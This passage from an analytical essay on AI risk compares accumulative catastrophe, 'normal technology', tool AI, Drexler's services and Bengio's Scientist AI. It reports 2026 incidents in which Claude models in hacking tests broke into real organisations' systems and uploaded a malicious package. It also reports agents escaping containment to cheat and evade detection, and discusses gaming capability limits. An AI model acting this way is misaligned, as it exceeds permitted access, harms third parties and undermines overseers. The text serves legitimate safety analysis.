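Shared software matters more than the number of things that could go wrong. If five systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing all five is one in ten billion. If all five rely on the same software, and there is a 1% chance that somebody exploits a flaw in it, the chance of losing all five is close to 1%.

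The classification gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell which items are serious and which are barely possible. Turchin and Denkenberger leave this to future work, arguing that nobody can estimate the probabilities of a full range of possibilities without first listing them. That is a good reason to make a list, but it isn't evidence that any item on it is more likely.

Their use of "narrow" is a bigger problem. It covers any AI that isn't improving itself, including a virus that models the outside world, converses with its victims and adapts to whatever hardware it finds. Such a virus would be quite general. Several of the worst scenarios therefore support the view that breadth makes AI more dangerous. The exceptions are the nuclear system and the pathogens, where the AI can be truly narrow because weapons or people carry out the other steps.

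### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh accepts that sudden catastrophes deserve study, but thinks researchers should pay equal attention to gradual ones. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", which excludes a long series of events that are disastrous only in combination. Kasirzadeh uses the name *decisive* hypothesis for the familiar story in which a superintelligence suddenly takes over. She proposes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where no single emission does much harm.

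Her illustrative scenario is set in 2040. Forged recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Household devices have become entry points for hackers. Then a cyberattack cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots begin, and people still don't believe official announcements, after years of distrusting them. Governments preoccupied with their own crises can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

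Almost any society suffers new harms every year and repairs some of the old ones, so the argument depends on what happens to the rate of repair. A simple model makes this clearer. Let damage run from 0 for a healthy society to 100 for collapse, and suppose that:

repair in a year = 0.2 × damage × (1 − damage/100)

The last factor means that a badly damaged society becomes worse at repairing itself. If new harms add 4 points a year, damage rises to about 28 and stays there. If they add 6, damage keeps rising until society collapses, because it can repair at most 5 points a year. Even at 4 points a year, a sudden shock that pushed damage above about 72 would lead to collapse, since repair would no longer keep up. Without the last factor, society would repair a fifth of the damage every year. Damage would then settle at 30 with 6 points of new harm a year, and society would recover from any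 shock short of complete collapse.

So Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires the harms to grow in number and also to weaken the institutions that would repair them. Her examples fit this requirement well, because distrust and censorship make it harder to notice and correct other problems.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. But COVID-19 is better evidence that shocks spread than that they are permanent. Most economies recovered within a few years, and the same connections helped scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines. She could argue more strongly that Germany and Japan rebuilt after 1945 with help from abroad, and that after a worldwide collapse there would be no undamaged region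 to send help.

Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to monitor them, with separate bodies watching each sector and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. This is sensible advice, but her hypothesis is still hard to test because she leaves open where the critical thresholds are. Without them, it is hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that merely has many problems.

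Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario also contains AI systems that do creative work and maintain themselves, so it isn't a world of narrow AI. It has no single powerful system with bad goals, though. She mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that people can recover from, and the evidence fits that version much better.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that gradual social harms deserve more attention, but doubt that such harms would be existential. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it resembles electricity or the internet, not that it is unimportant. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict how it will develop and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can keep under control.

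Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting organisations to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons, however fast the models improve. Careful institutions will also make a system prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would not be trusted with enough power to take over the world.

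The gradual harms that worry them most include inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. For attacks, they recommend defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so training a model to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work against a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. They recommend *resilience*, society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, over *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Nonproliferation offers no further protection if those few lose control of the AI.

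The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes the main case against them. The project also published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. It argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic program, but the project cites a study in which 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution's approval. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

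The AI Futures Project also objects to how Narayanan and Kapoor classify risks. They call a risk "speculative" if nobody yet knows whether its true probability is zero, and they put catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intent, in this category. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because it depends on events that haven't happened yet. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. It adds that in early 2020 many people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. The objection succeeds, because uncertainty about whether a risk is zero is a good reason to investigate it and doesn't justify acting as though it were zero.

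Kapoor and Narayanan answered a related criticism in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers no protection from misuse. Their case for resilience depends instead on whether a new ability helps defenders more than attackers. They point out that programs have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and became standard defensive tools because defenders could use them too. They admit that the change was painful at first and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

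The attacks of autumn 2026 support both parts of that answer. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them, as the case for resilience predicts. But many organisations hadn't adopted it, and defences only work if someone pays for them.

The two camps hardly disagree about limited systems. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), both agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, but they disagree about whether it is coming soon. The AI Futures Project accepts that outside defences may work indefinitely against weak systems but expects them to fail against much more capable ones, just as a good password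 is enough against a petty criminal but not against a national intelligence service.

Some of the joint statement's forecasts can already be checked. Both camps thought that AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September 2026. Both also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Claude found a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem more than two years before that date. People still choose most of the problems, so it is debatable whether AI works "independently", but the forecast was clearly too cautious about mathematics.

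That failure is stronger evidence about how fast methods improve than about how fast society changes, which is the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's main prediction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect people and organisations to determine that pace, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. But if systems keep improving this quickly, the two camps may soon stop recommending much the same policies.

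### Whether the two kinds of danger compete for attention

Many people who study the present harms of AI have complained that talk of extinction distracts from them. In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The division is partly personal. Kasirzadeh recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google to warn about existential risk, said that year that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a critic of bias in AI, were not "existentially serious" like his own. Turchin and Denkenberger write that some risks become "orphaned" because they are unfashionable or because rival groups of researchers each leave them to the other. Catastrophes from narrow AI are an obvious candidate, since they are too extreme for researchers who study present harms and involve too little intelligence for those who study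 existential risk.

The best experimental evidence goes against the complaint that talk of catastrophic AI risks distracts people from immediate harms. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

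These experiments measured what members of the public felt soon after reading a few headlines. The results don't rule out competition for money, staff or legislative time, because using these on one problem leaves less for the other, while people can more easily worry about both.

Policies can also conflict even if both get plenty of attention. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would concentrate power and leave many products dependent on the same few models. Releasing models openly would spread defensive tools more widely, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. They add that governments find restrictions tempting because a single authority can impose them, whereas resilience requires many agencies to cooperate for years.

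Many of their recommendations involve no such conflict. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better screening of DNA orders and money for hospitals to repair their computers would help whether the next attacker was a person with a narrow tool or an agent that nobody controlled.

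## Whether AI can be kept constrained

The surest way to avoid an agent that nobody controls would be never to build one. Dennett gave roughly this advice in 2019, writing that people need intelligent tools and already have enough conscious agents. Whether anyone can follow this advice depends partly on engineering and partly on what companies, armies and customers want.

### What a restorable agent has to lose

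Dennett's main reason for stopping at tools is his argument about promises. Dennett compares robots to Superman, who is too invulnerable to make a credible promise. One can write the underlying rule as an inequality. A self-interested agent will keep a promise if:

q × L > G

Here G is what the agent would gain by breaking the promise, q is the chance that it is caught and punished, and L is what it would lose if punished. For a person, L can include years of life. Dennett thinks L is close to zero for an agent that can be restored from a copy.

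A backup restores only an AI agent's software and memories. It doesn't refund a fine, reopen a closed account or win back customers. Suppose an agent could gain £1,000 by breaking a contract, with an 80% chance of being caught. If a third party holds a deposit of more than £1,250 (1,000 / 0.8), forfeited if the agent is caught, the agent will lose money on average by cheating, however many copies of it exist. Similarly, nobody can lock up a company, but companies can make credible promises partly because courts can seize their money.

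Losing access could also be a penalty, for instance if a marketplace banned the agent from trading. Reputation is less reliable, because a dishonest agent could start again under a new name. It works only if a good reputation takes time or money to build and other traders can tell which copies of an agent share it.

A more serious difficulty is that these penalties deter only an agent that values what it would lose. A system that finishes one task and stops has no use for money afterwards. Engineers could build an agent that cares about its money, access and survival, but in Bostrom's account these sub-goals would lead it to resist being switched off. Making an agent easier to punish may therefore make it more dangerous. Dennett thought imprisonment might matter to a robot if its designers first gave it a wanderlust that it couldn't turn off, but that desire would also make the robot harder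 to confine.

People also trust things they can't punish. They ride in lifts because engineers have tested them, and they rely on payment software that releases money automatically when goods arrive. Engineers can't yet understand a neural network well enough to prove that it would keep a promise, but if they could, its promise would be more credible than a person's.

Dennett was asking for an agent that deserves the status of a morally responsible person, and a deposit cannot make an agent deserve that status. His argument is a good reason to keep a person or company answerable for every agent, with money at stake, like the bond he wanted operators to post. It is a weaker reason not to build agents at all.

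### The pressure to remove the person

In Brockman's transcript of the Brooklyn debate, Chalmers calls Dennett's plan "a beautiful vision" but doubts it is realistic. His example is Tesla's navigation software, which at first gave advice to the driver and later gave instructions to the car.

Chalmers expected the same change in finance, science and war, because people would be too slow to keep up. He had also seen that principles might have little effect against such incentives. A conference he attended at Asilomar in California had adopted 23 principles for AI, including one to avoid an arms race. But when he asked an audience at West Point about superintelligence, they felt that an American one would be better than a Chinese one. Dennett didn't dispute the incentives, but answered that if they did make autonomous AI inevitable, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

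The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains the incentive with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much one can speed up a process by improving part of it:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If a person takes up half the time of a process and the machine that does the rest becomes 100 times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times faster. Without the person, it would be 200 times faster than it was originally. So the machine's owner gains more by removing the person as the machine gets faster.

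The delay from human checking is decisive in high-frequency trading, Branwen's example, but matters much less elsewhere. If a drug trial lasts three years, a week spent checking an AI system's choice of drug adds less than 1% to the total time.

Rules can also last a long time despite incentives to drop them. Regulators still require two pilots on airliners, although autopilots do most of the flying and airlines would save money by using one pilot. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Branwen accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Airliners and nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to regulate, since governments know who operates them.

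Consumer software is much harder to restrict. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month (*Fortune*, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...*, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, sometimes without being prompted. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had reached more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

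That is good evidence for Chalmers's prediction. The companies' main selling point is that the product can act as well as advise, and customers want that. However, the number of people who have set up an agent doesn't show how much they let it do. Somebody who uses Muse to sort email has given up much less control than somebody who lets it spend money without asking.

### Russell's middle ground

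Personal agents fall between Dennett's two categories of tools and colleagues. In Brooklyn, Stuart Russell had asked about this middle ground and given the example of AlphaGo, which was already extremely competent within the narrow domain of Go.

Dennett accepted that it exists. He said such systems would lack the ability to examine their own inner states, then to examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. He thought humans were the only animals that could do this. He later added that a system can test hypotheses before trying them in the world, and get all the benefits of doing so, "completely unconsciously".

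His answer weakens his own advice, because if planning doesn't require consciousness, avoiding conscious AI will not prevent anyone from building an agent that plans. Designers who want broad ability without a general agent have to constrain the system's goals and actions directly, and they have proposed several ways to do it.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity that hoped to make superintelligence safe by designing one with "Friendly" goals. Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, estimated that releasing such a system would have a more than 90% chance of ending as badly as releasing an unfriendly one, since its designers would be betting everything on an untested theory. He thought a tool would be far safer. His comparison comes down to two steps:

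1. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data.
2. A tool then displays the action, its likely effects and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action.

Google Maps works like a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no goal that would be served by tricking the driver into taking that route. Karnofsky noted that nearly all software can work this way, including Watson, which could have listed its candidate answers with their scores. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting them and explain why.

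Branwen replies that agents will be more intelligent than tools, as well as faster, because choosing their own actions helps them learn. For example, suppose that a cable with 1,000 joints has a single break, and that a test at any joint shows which side of it the break is on. Always testing the middle of the remaining stretch will find the break in about ten tests, while testing joints in random order will take about 670 on average.

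That is a real advantage, but it doesn't require much autonomy. A tool could recommend each test and a person could approve all ten. Branwen also counts it as agency when a network decides which part of a picture to examine more closely, but that takes far less autonomy than managing a bank account. The argument shows that a good tool needs some freedom to choose what to compute and what to ask for. The argument from speed and cost is better evidence that companies will prefer agents.

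A person who approves every action may also miss something. Branwen cites Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, who pointed out that a tool's summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people. Advice can also have large effects when many people follow it. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 drivers on it. If they split evenly, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Now an app tells everyone about a very short lane that joins the two narrow roads. Each driver can save time by taking both narrow roads, but once everyone does, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver gains by switching back, because the old route would now take 85. This is Braess's paradox, and Branwen notes that people have accused navigation apps of causing it in Los Angeles.

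Karnofsky's tool AI is general but lacks agency, which a user could restore with a short program that asks the tool for the best action, carries it out, adds the result to the data and asks again. Karnofsky thought it an advantage that programmers can separate calculation from execution, because they can then leave execution out, but the separation also makes it easy for someone else to add it. In the terms used earlier, the constraint on tool AI is a restraint rather than a limit on its ability.

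He had considered the objection that people would build agents to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theory, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Institute, but it means tool AI is safe only if somebody also polices everyone who has access to it.

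### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed dividing the work among many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part. He called this collection "comprehensive AI services". One service would develop new ones, so together the services could eventually cover every task that a general AI could do.

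Drexler's example of a safe service is translation. An excellent translator might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task ends when the text is translated. It would have no use for money or for surviving beyond that point. Drexler argues that such sub-goals are linked to final goals about the indefinite future, so a system can be extremely intelligent without having them. He also separates development from use. A company can test a finished service before releasing it, and the service doesn't need the ability to rewrite itself.

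Drexler intends the services in this design to be general when combined. He writes that the C in CAIS is effectively the same as the G in AGI, and he includes a service that coordinates the others and presents them to the user as one seamless system. The important question is whether the combination would also become an agent. Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

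This could happen if a company connected a planning service to a purchasing service and a monitoring service, and had the planner revise the plan whenever the monitor reported that profits had fallen. None of the parts would have a lasting goal, but the loop as a whole would act to increase profit until somebody stopped it. Testing the parts separately wouldn't reveal this, and testing every combination would be hard, because a hundred services have 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. The trading programs in the crash of May 2010 were much simpler than any of Drexler's services, and their owners didn't foresee how they would interact.

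Drexler also predicted that general agents would have little extra value once such services existed, so that few people would have a strong incentive to build risky ones. The popularity of Dots and Muse is some evidence against this, but it is not conclusive, because his scheme allows agents with bounded tasks such as booking a train. His picture fits less well with how developers now build AI. He expected them to assemble broad systems mainly from specialised parts, but one language model can translate, write software and plan a trip. When a company sells such a model as a translation service, the model still has abilities beyond that bounded task.

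### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, wants to build a system that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and "affordances", meaning ways to act on the world. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Narrow AI limits the intelligence. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, remove the goals, and reduce the affordances to one kind of output, the probability that an answer is true.

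The system would work out theories that explain its data, then average their predictions:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data well and are short to state. Suppose two theories have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that a new chemical plant will poison a river while the other gives 1%. The system would average the two and answer 45.5%. An ordinary neural network could settle on either theory, because both fit its data equally well, so it might confidently answer 1%.

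This caution would make the system useful as a *guardrail*, a check on other AI systems that blocks any action whose probability of harm is above a chosen limit. It could also help scientists choose experiments.

A predictor could still acquire goals by accident. If developers rewarded it whenever its published election forecasts came true, training would favour forecasts that helped cause the results they predicted. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that training never depend on the consequences of the system's answers. The paper also requires the data to separate "somebody claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human goals and lies without adopting them.

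Under these and other assumptions, they prove that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause a disaster, it would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many answers, and nothing in the training would push it to do so. As a rough illustration, if a disaster required forty separate errors in the same direction, each with an independent chance of one half, the probability would be:

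(1/2)^40 ≈ 1 in a trillion

The calculation would fail if a single mistake caused all forty errors, for instance because the data left out some hazard. The proof doesn't cover this, since Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. They also specify what the process for labelling claims and facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished method. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the underlying methods only on fairly small, specialised problems. The proof is a good reason to try the design, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build a competitive system this way.

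LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing the system. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars to the work and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

A user can build an agent from the Scientist AI, as with Karnofsky's tool. The 2025 paper describes a user who repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, uses other software to carry out the answers, and feeds the results back in. The 2026 proof doesn't rule this out. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes putting any necessary actions in separate code that people can audit, with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. That should work well while an honest operator runs the system, but a thief who copied the predictor could leave the guardrail out. Bengio and colleagues accept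 that laws and treaties would also be needed.

The Scientist AI still has an advantage over a tool made from an ordinary language model. If its training works as intended, any harmful goal must come from its users or the surrounding code, where others can look for it. A language model may have picked up goals from the human writing it imitates or from the rewards in its later training, and nobody can yet inspect it well enough to tell whether it has.

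### What happened in the 2026 security tests

Companies currently restrain most capable agents with instructions, training and limits on what they can reach. Several tests in 2026 showed how these restraints can fail together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside company. The tests were hacking exercises against practice targets. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected to the real internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models.

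The earliest case, in January, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to end the exercise, but the software prevented it. It then found and broke into an unrelated organisation's computer and viewed one person's private information. It considered that the computer might belong to an outsider in only 1% of its reasoning steps. Anthropic found this case less worrying than the others because the model had tried to stop. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

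Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's security and its models. It identified "motivated reasoning" in the models and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The models had also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide what they were doing.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes less innocent incidents from the same year, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks and tried to avoid detection.

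Anthropic's cases are evidence against relying only on bounded tasks to constrain agents. Each model had a small, well-defined task with a clear end and still went far outside it, because a broadly capable model can finish a task in ways nobody listed. Drexler's translator is safer because it can only produce text. Limiting what a system can access matters more than limiting its task, and in Anthropic's tests one wrong setting removed the limit on access.

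The incidents were rare. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in records that this search missed. The company then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious. Since Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, an outside check is valuable, and METR has agreed to investigate.

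Rare failures add up when millions of people have agents. If 10 million agents each did ten tasks a day and one task in a million went badly wrong, there would be 100 serious failures every day. That failure rate is invented, and the rate in hacking tests without safeguards is a poor guide to how often agents that sort email would fail. The example still shows why a safety record that would be excellent for one agent may not be good enough for all of them.

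The incidents also bear on Dennett's worry about responsibility. Nobody penalized Claude, and it is hard to see how anyone could have. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of a security company, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint. He added that AI companies that try to use such incidents for marketing and fundraising are "playing with fire". If courts hold the companies liable, the companies will have a reason to check the settings, because they have a great deal to lose.

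### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Restraints are easier to maintain on a system that is not much cleverer than the people maintaining them. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

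An agreement would address part of Chalmers's objection, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while companies that slow down together needn't. But each has to be able to tell whether the others are complying, so the agreement needs a good measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

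Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely continuations that would leave a reader as uncertain as the model is. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and the later model's loss of 0.76 to about 2.1. Companies can calculate perplexity precisely and with little compute, long before anyone finds out everything a model can do.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. The figures he released support his first objection, because an agreed minimum loss of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 (0.876) but allowed the more capable o3 (0.902).

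A company could also easily game the test by keeping its model bad at predicting the test's particular text while improving it at everything else. The push toward reinforcement learning may be the most serious problem, because Bengio considers rewarding a model for results one of the main ways to give it unintended goals. A limit of this kind could make systems more like agents without making them much less capable.

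Perplexity is also a strange measure of how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people were already worse at this task than quite small models, which were far less capable than people in most other ways. Setting a limit would therefore require comparing models with one another or using other tests alongside perplexity. Broad tests of ability would be harder to game, but developers would have to keep replacing them as models improved. A limit on computing power would also go out of date as algorithms improved.

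Limits on ability would not regulate autonomy, even if ability could be measured perfectly. The models that broke into real systems in 2026 were not superintelligent, and a company could stay below every agreed limit while selling agents with access to their owners' email and money. Those agents need separate rules about what they may access and spend, and who pays for any damage they do.
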